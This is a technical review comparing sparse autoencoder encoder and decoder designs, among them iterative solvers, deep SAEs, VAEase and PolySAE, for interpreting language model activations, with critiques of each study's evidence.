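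In another test, the researchers supplied the true dictionary but not the codes. The hidden-layer encoders scored nearly 10% higher than the linear-threshold encoder, and inference-time optimisation did best.

The advantage changed when the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, as they do on a real network. The standard autoencoder, the hidden-layer version and inference-time optimisation recovered the codes about equally well, with the hidden-layer version slightly ahead. Iterative sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than all three. Iterative sparse coding and the hidden-layer version also learned directions that matched the true ones about 10% better than the standard autoencoder's did. A solver therefore helped when it was used during training, but did little when applied to a dictionary already trained with a standard encoder.

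*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem further. Klindt co-authored both papers. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, it recovered the codes with an average correlation of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations of features, even with 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, it did not meaningfully outperform the autoencoder's own encoder, because many decoder directions were wrong. The autoencoders included ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k designs, as well as matching pursuit, which builds a solver into the encoder, so using such an encoder does not guarantee good directions.

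More data did not close the gap for the autoencoders. With 100 features, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, dictionary learning with FISTA improved from a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples. But at 10,000 features, its correlation fell to about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main bottleneck. This is compatible with the amortisation-gap theorem, which assumes that the dictionary is already correct.

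### The comparison on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries on the 768-dimensional activations at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Each had 16,896 latents and was trained on 406 million tokens of web text. One used a standard ReLU encoder, one used an encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and one used the locally competitive algorithm, a form of iterative sparse coding.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | L0 | Dead latents | Median explanation score |
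|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The hidden-layer encoder reduced the error by about 10% while using fewer active latents, so its better reconstruction did not come from a denser code. The L0 for sparse coding counts only latents above a small cutoff, because the method left most latents tiny but not exactly zero. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's low explanation score to poor tuning.

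For the explanation score, they sampled 500 latents from each dictionary. GPT-4o explained each latent using the ten tokens on which the latent was most active and the output tokens that its decoder direction promotes or suppresses. A second instance used the explanation to classify at least five new active examples and five inactive ones as active or inactive. The score is the F1 of these classifications, so it is not directly comparable with the correlation-based scores described earlier.

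Several differences besides nonlinearity could explain the jump to 0.83. The hidden-layer encoder has about 149 million weights, excluding biases, compared with 13 million in the standard one. A fairer test would compare dictionaries trained with equal computation, or include a wider linear dictionary. The hidden-layer dictionary also had fewer live latents (about 13,200, compared with 15,000), and a dictionary that loses its rare or untidy latents may score better on those that remain. The baseline used ReLU with a penalty on latent size, and the paper leaves top-k and JumpReLU to future work.

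The score may also favour latents with broad, simple rules. The paper's examples for the hidden-layer encoder include latents for "to" before an infinitive and "than" in comparisons, while those for the standard encoder include latents for punctuation in timestamps and "first" in "first come, first served". Six examples are too few to establish a general difference, but the test should control for how often each latent is active. The test also based its explanations on only the strongest activations, which can hide unrelated meanings at weaker ones.

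The significance test adds little confidence. The paper reports a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856 for the difference between the three methods, but with 500 scores per method this statistic cannot exceed 1,499. Either the test counted more than one score per latent or the figure is wrong. The gap between the medians is still large, but its cause is unknown, and O'Neill and colleagues say it needs investigation.

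### Tests on newer dictionaries

Later work has tested solvers on top-k dictionaries, with uneven gains. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained dictionaries in which each decoder direction has only a few nonzero entries, then replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. The replacement shortened the error vector by 15–25% on the small language model Pythia-70M.

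On larger models, Mendoza-Smith measured how much predictive performance the model keeps when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 is as bad as setting the activation to zero. With seven nonzero entries per direction, the solver raised this measure from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama-3.2-1B. With 102 entries, the gains for the two models were 0.014 and 0.040.

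These gains may not carry over to ordinary top-k dictionaries. The encoder in this design must use the decoder's transpose as its weights, which makes it weaker than a standard encoder with its own weights. The ordinary dictionaries in the same comparison gained only 0.003 to 0.007, but they had 240 or 816 latents for activations with 2,048 dimensions. The amortisation-gap theorem requires more features than dimensions, so it does not apply to them. The earlier test on Gemma, where a solver helped only slightly, is more informative about ordinary wide dictionaries.

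Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared complete methods on real activations by training classifiers on the codes. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, dictionary learning with the FISTA solver averaged 95.8% accuracy, a top-k autoencoder 94.6%, and a classifier on the raw activations 95.6%. Dictionary learning beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks, but its average was only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the raw activations.

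Neither paper measured explanation scores for an encoder with a hidden layer, so the evidence that such an encoder yields more explainable latents still comes from one layer of GPT-2 Small.

### Whether a strong encoder finds too much

Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because it scales to large datasets and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from an activation even when the model itself cannot access them. Finding the exact sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so they were certain that the network does not do this. A standard sparse autoencoder has much the same structure as the MLP layers in a language model, so they expected it to be similarly able to separate features.

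O'Neill and colleagues reply that this restriction is too strict. A transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so an encoder with one linear map may be too simple for them. They also cite the GPT-2 scores as evidence that a more complex encoder doesn't necessarily make latents less interpretable.

The reply addresses the worry about unintelligible latents better than the worry about access. Access depends on whether later layers can read a feature, however many steps earlier layers may have needed to build it. Later layers can also compute over several steps, so they may be able to use a feature that one MLP layer cannot isolate. But a good explanation score does not show that the model uses the feature, since the encoder could compute an easily described property that later layers don't use.

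With a linear decoder, a latent reduces the reconstruction error only by adding its fixed vector on the right inputs. This prevents even a strong encoder from storing a whole activation in one number, as it could with a sufficiently flexible decoder. The encoder can still choose those inputs by a rule that the model never applies, such as one that splits a feature into two latents according to some detail of the context. Removing a latent's contribution and measuring the change in the model's output tests whether the direction matters, but not whether the model applies the encoder's rule. Controls with randomly initialised networks can show how much apparent structure the method finds in a model that has learned nothing.

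### What remains fixed and what becomes harder to trace

A stronger encoder leaves the main uses of the decoder intact. Researchers can still compare a latent's direction with the weights of later layers, remove the latent's contribution from an activation, or increase that contribution to steer the model.

Detection is less simple. In a linear-threshold encoder, each latent's row of encoder weights is its detection direction. In a transformer, the activation in the main pathway between layers is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the inner product of the detection direction with each output gives that component's exact share of the latent's value before the threshold, apart from the constant terms. The encoder weights alone also show which earlier directions would raise or lower the latent.

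In the 120° example, the correct encoder has no such single direction. The first latent equals ⅔(r₁ − r₃) when it is active with the second, and ⅔(r₁ − r₂) when it is active with the third, so the same upstream change can affect it differently in the two cases. Orthogonal matching pursuit computes the latents' values by a least-squares fit to all the chosen directions, so replacing one active latent can change how the others depend on the activation.

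A researcher can often still calculate a local detection direction for a particular input. Hidden-layer encoders with ReLU units, matching pursuit and SpaDE are all linear as long as the same units or latents remain selected. The researcher can then use the local direction to attribute the latent's value, apart from a constant, to upstream components. This does not explain why the encoder selected that latent over its competitors, and a larger upstream change may alter the selection. Tracing what activates a latent across many inputs therefore requires many local directions, whereas a standard encoder needs only one.

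Iterative encoders are also slower. On one graphics processor, Mendoza-Smith's trained encoder handled about 1.8 million tokens per second, roughly 140 times as many as orthogonal matching pursuit, which handled about 13,000. Mendoza-Smith recommends orthogonal matching pursuit for offline analysis and the trained encoder for live use.

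## Training a neural network as the decoder

A network decoder has at least one hidden nonlinear layer between the code and the reconstruction. Its latents no longer have fixed decoder directions, but it can fit curved structure and combine latents nonlinearly. Experiments so far show lower reconstruction error than with a linear decoder at the same L0. It is harder to tell how much of this improvement comes from fitting structure in the activations, because the extra layers also add weights and a flexible decoder can extract several facts from one latent.

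### The deep sparse autoencoder

Abraham, in *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (2025), put hidden layers on both sides of the code. The activations came from GPT-2 Small after layer 8, where each is a vector of 768 numbers. In the version with one hidden layer on each side, an activation passes through four matrices:

1. The first encoder matrix maps the 768 numbers to 1,536 hidden units with ReLU.
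2. The second maps those units to 24,576 latents, of which top-k keeps the 128 largest.
3. The first decoder matrix maps the code to another 1,536 hidden units with ReLU.
4. The last matrix maps those units to the 768 numbers of the reconstruction.

A deeper version adds a layer of 3,072 units on each side, next to the code. The shallow baseline is a standard top-k dictionary with no hidden layers and the same number of latents. Each decoder matrix started as the transpose of the matching encoder matrix, and its columns were held at length 1 throughout training. The loss also included activation decay, Abraham's term for a small penalty on the mean square of the latents, which was meant to reduce the number of dead latents.

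In a separate comparison with 12,288 latents, the version with one hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder reached a lower reconstruction error than the shallow dictionary at the same k. Abraham found this unsurprising because the deeper design can represent everything the shallow one can. A hidden layer twice as wide as the activation is enough to make this possible, since one ReLU unit can carry the positive part of each coordinate and another the negative part.

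Abraham also tested whether the latents could still be explained, using automated interpretability software from the research group EleutherAI. The software's detection test scores predictions of whether a latent is active anywhere in a passage, and its fuzzing test scores predictions of which words the latent is active on. Both deep versions scored slightly higher than the shallow one on detection and no lower on fuzzing.

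Abraham argues that this would be unlikely if standard dictionaries worked only because activations are sums of linear features, since extra layers should then mix the separated features up again. But Abraham also allows that the encoder's hidden layers may simply group linear features that tend to occur together, and the decoder's hidden layers may ungroup them. The activations could then be entirely linear, and the network decoder would only shorten the code.

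### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

The dictionaries had the same number of latents but very different numbers of weights. Excluding biases, the shallow one had 2 × 768 × 24,576 ≈ 38 million weights, and the one with a hidden layer on each side had 2 × (768 × 1,536 + 1,536 × 24,576) ≈ 78 million. Most of the increase comes from the latents' connections, since each latent connects to 1,536 hidden units on each side instead of 768 coordinates.

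| Design with 24,576 latents | Weights | Latents in a shallow dictionary of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 38 million | 24,576 |
| One hidden layer on each side | 78 million | 50,688 |
| Two hidden layers on each side | 163 million | 105,984 |

Wider linear dictionaries usually reconstruct better too, so a fair comparison for the 78-million-weight version would be a shallow dictionary with about 50,000 latents. Abraham did not train one, but suggests shrinking the deep dictionary as a control instead. With 11,520 latents, the version with one hidden layer on each side would have 38 million weights, the same as the baseline.

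The design also changes the encoder and the decoder together. O'Neill and colleagues had already lowered the error on GPT-2 by adding a hidden layer to the encoder alone, so some of Abraham's gain may come from the encoder. Abraham tried a version that changed only the encoder early on but set it aside, partly because its dead latents responded differently to design changes and partly because interpretable latents would be more surprising with a network decoder. That choice makes sense for a first experiment, but without that version as a control, the results don't show how much the decoder contributes.

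The explanation scores are also weak evidence, for a similar reason. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that dictionaries for transformers with random weights score about as well as dictionaries for trained ones. So the deep dictionary's scores show that its latents aren't gibberish, but not that they match anything GPT-2 computes.

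### More dead latents with depth

Abraham counts a latent as dead if it has not been active in the last 1.5 million inputs. The share of dead latents tended to grow with depth, and Abraham calls this the project's biggest technical problem.

The hidden ReLU layer is a plausible cause. Its outputs are never negative, so the hidden vectors for different activations share a large component. On almost every input, latents whose weights align with that component get high values, and latents whose weights point against it get low values. Top-k then keeps selecting the same latents, and the rest receive no training signal from the reconstruction.

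Abraham later almost eliminated the dead latents by penalising differences between the latents' average activations before top-k, which fits this account. A commenter involved with EleutherAI's training software reported success with other fixes, including the optimisers Muon and Signum and a schedule that lowers k during training.

The published scores predate these fixes. EleutherAI's software leaves dead latents out of the scoring, so the deep and shallow averages cover different numbers of latents. Abraham also worries that losing latents changes what the remaining ones have to represent, and therefore does not claim that either design is more interpretable.

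The same commenter also tried stacking several sparse layers, with skip connections between them, on one layer of TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. Going from one top-k layer to five cut the unexplained variance by 84%, but making a single layer five times wider, with five times as many active latents, gave similar gains. This is the closest thing here to a comparison of depth and width at equal size, but it is an informal result on a tiny model, and the stack contains several sparse codes where Abraham's design has one.

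### The scale of a latent

A penalty on the latents' size leaves a scaling ambiguity, which fixing the length of the decoder directions removes when the decoder is linear.

A network decoder gives training more ways to shrink the latents without changing the reconstruction. Suppose it computes

x̂ = W₂ ReLU(W₁z + b₁)

Dividing z by 10 and multiplying W₁ by 10 leaves the output unchanged but cuts a penalty on the sum of the latents tenfold. Fixing the columns of W₁ isn't enough, because training can still divide z and b₁ by 10, which makes every hidden unit ten times smaller, and multiply W₂ by 10 to compensate. A constraint therefore has to cover every layer, as Abraham's does. Even with that constraint, a hidden vector of length 1 can produce an output of length √1,536, or about 39, if the output directions of all 1,536 hidden units coincide.

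*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a second penalty on the decoder's weights, which adds another coefficient to tune. Top-k avoids the ambiguity, but it uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated activations, and its abrupt switching can slow training.

### VAEase

Lu and colleagues' alternative, VAEase, starts from the variational autoencoder. In that design, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random value z drawn from the corresponding normal distribution. The loss divides the squared reconstruction error by a noise level γ, which is learned during training, and charges each latent

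½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the model minimizes it for an unneeded latent by filling that latent with pure noise. An active latent has a σ close to zero and passes its mean to the decoder almost exactly. Because the penalty depends on both σ and the size of the mean, shrinking the mean alone does not eliminate the penalty on an active latent.

The noise causes a problem because it reaches the decoder. With a linear decoder, a latent with decoder direction w adds σ²‖w‖²/γ to the loss. If σ = 1, ‖w‖ = 1 and γ = 0.01, an inactive latent adds 100. As γ falls towards zero, the model can avoid this penalty only by shrinking w to zero. But all inputs share the same w, so a latent that is inactive on some inputs becomes useless on the rest. The model settles on one fixed set of active latents for every input, which defeats the purpose of a sparse dictionary.

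A nonlinear decoder could in principle reserve a few latents to indicate which of the others carry information and which carry noise. Lu and colleagues consider this impractical, since a decoder complex enough to learn this could also overfit.

VAEase instead multiplies each latent by a gate before the decoder receives it:

z̃ = (1 − σ)z

When σ is near 1, the decoder receives nearly zero, and when σ is near 0, it receives nearly the mean. The variance of the noise that reaches the decoder is σ²(1 − σ)², which is zero when σ is 0 or 1. An inactive latent can therefore keep a nonzero w for the inputs that require it. Giving the decoder σ as an extra input would not work, because training could then encode the information in σ itself, with little penalty and no pressure towards sparsity.

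### What the VAEase theorem covers

Lu and colleagues prove that, as γ goes to zero, the reconstruction error of the best VAEase solutions for data on a union of manifolds goes to zero, and at almost every point the number of active latents equals the dimension of the manifold that the point lies on. A manifold here is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface, that can be mapped smoothly and reversibly onto flat space of the same dimension. The proof assumes that each manifold carries some probability, and that this probability does not concentrate on a lower-dimensional part of it. It also assumes that the encoder's mean and the decoder have bounded slopes, and that there are at least as many latents as the dimensions of all the manifolds added together.

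Some of the cases that motivate network decoders don't meet these assumptions. For example, the theorem doesn't cover the weekday circle, because no smooth, reversible map takes a full circle onto a line.

Superposition is a bigger difficulty. The theorem assumes each data point lies on one shape from a list, whereas a language model's activation is thought to be a sum of many features. If there are 100 straight features and exactly two are active at a time, the 4,950 possible pairs each give a two-dimensional shape. The theorem then calls for 9,900 latents, while a linear dictionary would need 100.

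The result also concerns how many latents are active and does not determine what they mean. Two latents that describe a surface could be any smooth pair of coordinates on it, so retraining may give different ones. The theorem does not show that training reaches the best solution, although Lu and colleagues show that the VAEase loss can have fewer bad stopping points than a size penalty when the decoder's directions are fixed and mutually perpendicular.

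### VAEase in experiments

The clearest results come from synthetic data with four curved shapes of 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space. Every method had a network decoder and 60 latents, and reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the methods differed in how many latents they used on each shape.

| Method | 5-dimensional | 5-dimensional | 10-dimensional | 10-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
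| VAEase | 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Top-k, with k = 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 17 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute values | 20 | 26 | 39 | 29 |

The counts are based on each latent's average over a whole shape, so the count for top-k can exceed k because top-k did not use the same set of latents throughout each shape.

Lu and colleagues then trained the methods on about 2.1 million activations of 512 numbers each, from an intermediate layer of a Pythia language model.

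| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| Top-k | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute values | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |

VAEase had 12% less error than top-k with 25% fewer active latents. But all the decoders in this test were linear, so the gain comes from the gate and the loss, and the result does not show how network decoders would perform. The dictionaries were also unusually small, with only 300 latents, fewer than the activation has dimensions. VAEase's encoder needed an extra layer to output σ, which gave it more weights than the top-k version. Lu and colleagues did not try to interpret the latents, so there are no explanation scores to compare with the error.

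The advantage was less clear in the paper's tests of network decoders on real data, all of which used small images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, VAEase used fewer active latents than top-k (12.4 against 15.0) but had slightly more error (8.39 against 8.11). On handwritten digits, it had slightly less error (9.71 against 10.1) with about the same number of active latents.

### Packing several facts into one latent

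Comparisons at equal L0 assume that each active latent carries about one fact. With a network decoder, that assumption can fail badly.

Suppose an activation depends on two values, each a whole number from 0 to 9. The value a measures how formal the text is, and b measures how far into the sentence the token comes. Each has its own direction, so the activation is a·d₁ + b·d₂. A linear dictionary needs two latents to reconstruct it. A network decoder can manage with one:

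z = 10a + b

If a = 3 and b = 7, then z = 37. The decoder can find the tens digit by counting how many multiples of ten z has reached. For whole numbers, ReLU(z − 9) − ReLU(z − 10) is 0 up to 9 and 1 from 10 onwards. Eight more pairs of units do the same at 20, 30, and so on through 90. The sum of the nine differences is a, and subtracting 10a from z leaves b. With one more unit to carry z itself, 19 hidden units are enough. The reconstruction is exact, and L0 falls from 2 to 1 although the code contains the same two facts.

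Passages sorted by the latent's value are hard to reconcile. The value is 39 for a token near the end of a sentence and 40 for one at the start, while tokens at the same place in their sentences are scattered across 7, 17, 27 and so on. An explainer given only the strongest activations, from 90 to 99, would identify very formal text but miss sentence position. Its explanation could still score well if the active examples in the test also came from the top of the range.

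Packing can also put unrelated concepts in separate bands of one latent, such as French text at low values and legal citations at high ones. A linear decoder discourages this because it would have to use one direction for both concepts, which would raise the error unless their directions were already similar. A network decoder can give each band its own direction.

Testing on new data detects only the crudest form of packing. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that a variational autoencoder with a powerful enough decoder can reconstruct any finite training set from a single active latent, whatever the true structure. A decoder that has memorised its training set should do badly on new activations. But the tens-and-units code is a general rule, so it works just as well on new data.

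The variational penalty does not reliably prevent packing either. If a latent's values are spread out like a standard normal distribution, its average penalty is about −ln σ. Two latents that each distinguish about ten levels need a σ of roughly 0.1, for a total penalty of 2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.6. One latent that distinguishes a hundred levels needs a σ of roughly 0.01 and has the same penalty, ln 100. In the VAEase theorem, the decoder's bounded slope and a noise level that goes to zero together rule out packing, but trained networks have nonzero noise and often steep slopes.

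It is unknown whether Abraham's dictionaries pack in this way. The version with one hidden layer on each side has only 1,536 decoder units for 24,576 latents. At 19 units per latent, they could unpack about 80 latents, with none left for ordinary reconstruction. Latents could share units or pack less tightly, but widespread packing seems unlikely at that size. Grouping features that occur together, as Abraham suggests, would take fewer units. One latent that Abraham describes responds to refusal, acceptance, requests and desire, which could be a single broad concept or several narrower ones at different strengths.

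The EleutherAI commenter proposed a test that could tell these apart. It divides a latent's activations into bands by strength, has a language model explain each band separately, and measures how well the explanations agree. Some disagreement is harmless, since "dogs" in the lower band and "dogs at the park" in the upper one would suggest a single concept that becomes more specific. Linear dictionaries also have latents with unrelated meanings at low strength, so the relevant measure is how much worse the network decoder does than a linear one on the same test.

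Another check is to raise one latent through its range while holding the others fixed, and track the reconstruction. It moves along a straight line if the decoder is linear, and should follow a smooth path if the feature is curved. In the tens-and-units example, the component along d₂ climbs from 0 to 9 ten times and drops back to 0 nine times.

### Other network decoders

Most other recent network decoders use codes so different from a sparse dictionary's that their results are hard to compare.

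*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses as its code one vector chosen from a learned list of 400. The decoder adds a linear map of that vector to the output of a small network with 128 hidden units. Each vector is either chosen or not, which rules out packing information by strength and limits the decoder to 400 different reconstructions. A plain table of 400 vectors could store the same outputs, so the nonlinear part may help training but adds nothing to what the finished decoder can express.

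Yu and colleagues compared their codes with existing sparse autoencoders by removing a concept's direction from the last-layer activation and measuring how much the model's confidence changed. On a news-classification task with Qwen3.5-2B, removing the code's direction changed confidence by 0.444, compared with 0.338 for a direction built from the most active latent. On movie reviews, the figures were 0.296 and 0.058. But the ranking depends on how one edits the sparse autoencoder. On a toxicity task, directly switching off its five most active latents changed confidence by 0.327, more than the 0.304 for the code. The test doesn't use the trained decoder, and Yu and colleagues did not compare reconstruction error or match the number of weights.

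Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* keeps a sparse autoencoder to represent feature identity and adds a trained component to represent how features combine. This component can be trained after the autoencoder or jointly with it. Keeping the two separate at least lets researchers ask how much of the reconstruction depends on the combinations.

The most extreme network decoder is a whole language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an autoencoder that replaces the sparse code with an English description. One language model turns an activation into text, and another turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards a small squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed vector. Training was unstable when both models started as exact copies of the model under study, so they first learn from activations paired with summaries.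 Claude wrote each summary from the text leading up to the activation.

L0 does not apply to such a code. The code is readable because it is in English. The summaries encourage this at the start, but the later reward does not directly preserve it. The wording could start to carry information beyond its ordinary meaning, which would be another form of packing.

The descriptions do contain information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested whether their descriptions reveal attributes such as a writer's age group or native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations from a document than when it read the document itself. But both halves of the autoencoder also started from Qwen3-8B, so a reader not derived from that model would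 be a better test of whether the words mean what they appear to mean.

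## Using polynomials to limit the nonlinearity

A polynomial decoder builds its output from powers and products of latents, each multiplied by a coefficient. It can follow a curve and combine latents nonlinearly, but much less freely than a network decoder. If no power is higher than three, each coordinate of the reconstruction can reverse direction at most twice as one latent grows. A cubic decoder therefore can't unpack the tens-and-units code, which requires a coordinate to climb ten times and drop back nine times. It could still give a latent's low values one meaning and its high values another. The coefficients are in the weights, so a researcher can look up how strongly two latents interact without running the model.

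### The PolySAE decoder

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) keeps the standard linear-threshold encoder and adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder. Its main example is the word "Starbucks". A linear dictionary can give the word its own latent, which hides the word's parts, or it can add a "star" latent to a "coffee" latent, which may miss what is specific to the brand. A decoder term containing the product of the two latents could supply what the sum misses.

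A separate vector for every pair would be far too expensive, since 16,384 latents form 134 million pairs. PolySAE therefore sends all the interactions through a small shared projection. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, the decoder works as follows:

1. A matrix U turns the code z into 768 numbers, p = Uᵀz.
2. A second matrix, C₁, maps p to the linear part of the reconstruction.
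3. The decoder takes the first 64 entries of p, called q here, squares each one, and maps the squares to activation space with C₂.
4. It also cubes each entry of q and maps the cubes with C₃.

The reconstruction is the sum of these parts:

x̂ = b + C₁p + λ₂C₂q² + λ₃C₃q³

Here q² and q³ mean entry-by-entry powers, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned numbers. If both are zero, the decoder is linear. For the three larger models in the experiments, q has 128 entries.

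Training keeps the columns of U perpendicular and of length 1 by correcting U after every step. This stops two columns from describing the same combination of latents. The constraint doesn't restrict the linear part, because C₁ can stretch and rotate the result, so any linear decoder can still be written as C₁Uᵀ.

A standard dictionary of this size has about 25.2 million parameters. PolySAE adds

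768² + 768 × (64 + 64) + 2 = 688,130

or about 0.69 million, an increase of 2.7%. Most of the increase is C₁, which doesn't let the linear part express anything new. The matrices for the squares and cubes account for only about 98,000 parameters.

### How one latent makes a curve

Suppose only latent i is active. Then every entry of q is proportional to zᵢ, its square to zᵢ², and its cube to zᵢ³. The reconstruction is

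x̂ = b + zᵢdᵢ + zᵢ²eᵢ + zᵢ³gᵢ

where dᵢ, eᵢ and gᵢ are fixed vectors that follow from the weights. As the latent grows, the reconstruction moves along a cubic curve, so the latent has no single decoder direction even when nothing else is active.

The curve can follow an arc closely, but it can't stay on a circle, because its squared distance from any fixed point is a polynomial in zᵢ that grows without limit unless the reconstruction is constant. For the same reason, a latent value far above those seen in training can move the reconstruction far away.

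Interactions appear when a second latent becomes active, because the decoder adds the latents' contributions to q before squaring. If one latent contributes 0.3 to an entry of q and another contributes 0.2, the square of their sum is 0.25, while their separate squares, 0.09 and 0.04, add up to 0.13. The remaining 0.12 is the interaction term, and how to share it between the latents is a separate problem. The cubes add more interaction terms, such as zᵢ²zⱼ.

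Curvature and interaction are therefore hard to separate in this design. Two latents do not interact if they use different entries of q, but q has only 64 entries, so at most 64 latents could each have their own. In a dictionary with thousands of curved features, many would have to interact whether or not their concepts were related.

### What the interaction terms can depend on

The shared projection imposes a stronger limit. In all four models, p has as many entries as the activation, so C₁ is a square matrix, and a trained square matrix almost always has an inverse. If y = C₁p is the linear part of the reconstruction, then p = C₁⁻¹y. Each entry of q is therefore a linear function of y, and the squares and cubes depend on the latents only through y.

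PolySAE's decoder is therefore equivalent to an ordinary linear decoder followed by one fixed cubic map. Different sets of latents that add up to the same y receive the same correction, so the decoder cannot learn a correction for "star" with "coffee" that doesn't also apply to any other set with the same sum. The quadratic corrections for all 134 million pairs also lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, because they are linear combinations of the 64 columns of C₂.

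This makes the design easier to study than the number of pairs suggests. A researcher could inspect the 64 directions that feed q and see the nonlinear effect of each one on the reconstruction. But this also makes it less plausible that the decoder has learned separately how each pair of concepts combines.

The "Starbucks" argument has another gap. Koromilas and colleagues say a linear decoder can't distinguish a composition from co-occurrence, but a product term adds its vector whenever both latents are active on the same token. If the two latents had the same values for the brand and for an unrelated mention of stars and coffee, PolySAE would give the same output for both, as any decoder would.

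### Reconstruction and probing results

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and linear dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Every dictionary had 16,384 latents and k = 64. They tried top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training as ways of making the code sparse. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so the number kept can differ between tokens. Matryoshka training also requires shorter prefixes of the latent list to reconstruct the activation on their own.

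PolySAE did not reconstruct activations better overall. To two decimal places, its error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. With top-k, the error rose from 0.52 to 0.55 on GPT-2 and from 1.59 to 1.65 on Gemma. These errors are not divided by the activations' variance, so they are comparable only within a model. Replacing activations with reconstructions affected the models' predictions about equally for both kinds of dictionary.

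PolySAE can represent every linear decoder, so a perfectly trained version would reconstruct its training data at least as well as the linear one. Its small losses in reconstruction must therefore come from training, and they provide no evidence that the linear decoder was missing multiplicative structure.

PolySAE's latents did better on probing. For each task, such as identifying a text's language or a biography's profession, the researchers picked the single latent whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a classifier on it alone. PolySAE raised the F1 score by about 8 percentage points on average over the 12 comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.7 points for top-k on Gemma to 12.3 for BatchTopK on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M.

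A single-latent score is low if a dictionary spreads a concept over several latents, even when those latents together contain all the information. Koromilas and colleagues also report how much the scores rise when the classifier may use five latents. Adding those gains to the single-latent scores gives the following results for the top-k dictionaries:

| Model | Linear, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Linear, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
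|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

With top-k, PolySAE's average advantage over the linear dictionary across the four models falls from 5.8 points with one latent to 0.8 with the best five. On GPT-2 the gap shrinks from 10.8 points to 2.4, and on Gemma the linear dictionary moves 7 points ahead. PolySAE's advantage remains larger with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, but top-k gives the best linear five-latent score on every model, so it is the strongest linear baseline. PolySAE mostly seems to concentrate a concept in one latent, which helps someone who reads latents one at a time, but it adds little information to the best five.

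It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the polynomial terms. The classifiers use only the latents, which come from the encoder, so the decoder affects their scores only through training. In an ablation on GPT-2, a polynomial decoder without the low-rank limit scored 76.0. Limiting the interactions to 64 dimensions lowered this to 75.0, and making U's columns perpendicular, which adds no interactions, raised it to 77.9. The missing control is a linear decoder of the form C₁Uᵀ with the same constraint on U and no squares or cubes.

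Koromilas and colleagues also measured how far apart a latent's values are for positive and negative examples, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values in one group must move to match the other. It was about 2 to 10 times larger for PolySAE in most comparisons. This result is harder to interpret than the F1 scores because the distance, unlike F1, doubles when all of a latent's values double. The comparison is therefore only meaningful if the latents are on the same scale.

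### Whether the interactions mean anything

To look for meaningful interactions, the researchers took the 10,000 latents in the GPT-2 dictionary with the highest total activation. These form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361 had a non-negligible quadratic interaction. They gave 70,000 of these pairs to GPT-4o-mini, along with the tokens that most activate each latent and passages in which both are active. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each passage matched the concept that the two latents suggest together. It scored 8,550 pairs (12%) above 0.9.

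Some of the published examples are easy to follow. A latent for "Canada" and one for "oil" are both active in a passage about the Keystone pipeline. A latent for "ers" and one for "administration" are active on "Administrators". A latent whose top tokens are "train" and "rail" is active alongside one for diet and fitness on "weight train", where an interaction could plausibly correct for the ambiguity of "train".

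However, the score doesn't measure the effect of the interaction vector. GPT-4o-mini was given only tokens and passages, so two latents from a linear dictionary could earn a high score by being active together in a suitable passage. The 12% should be compared with the result for pairs that have weak interactions, or pairs from a linear dictionary, matched for how often they are active together. Koromilas and colleagues count the 8,550 pairs as concepts that PolySAE adds to the linear dictionary, but without such a comparison we can't rule out that many of them are ordinary pairs of latents with an intelligible overlap.

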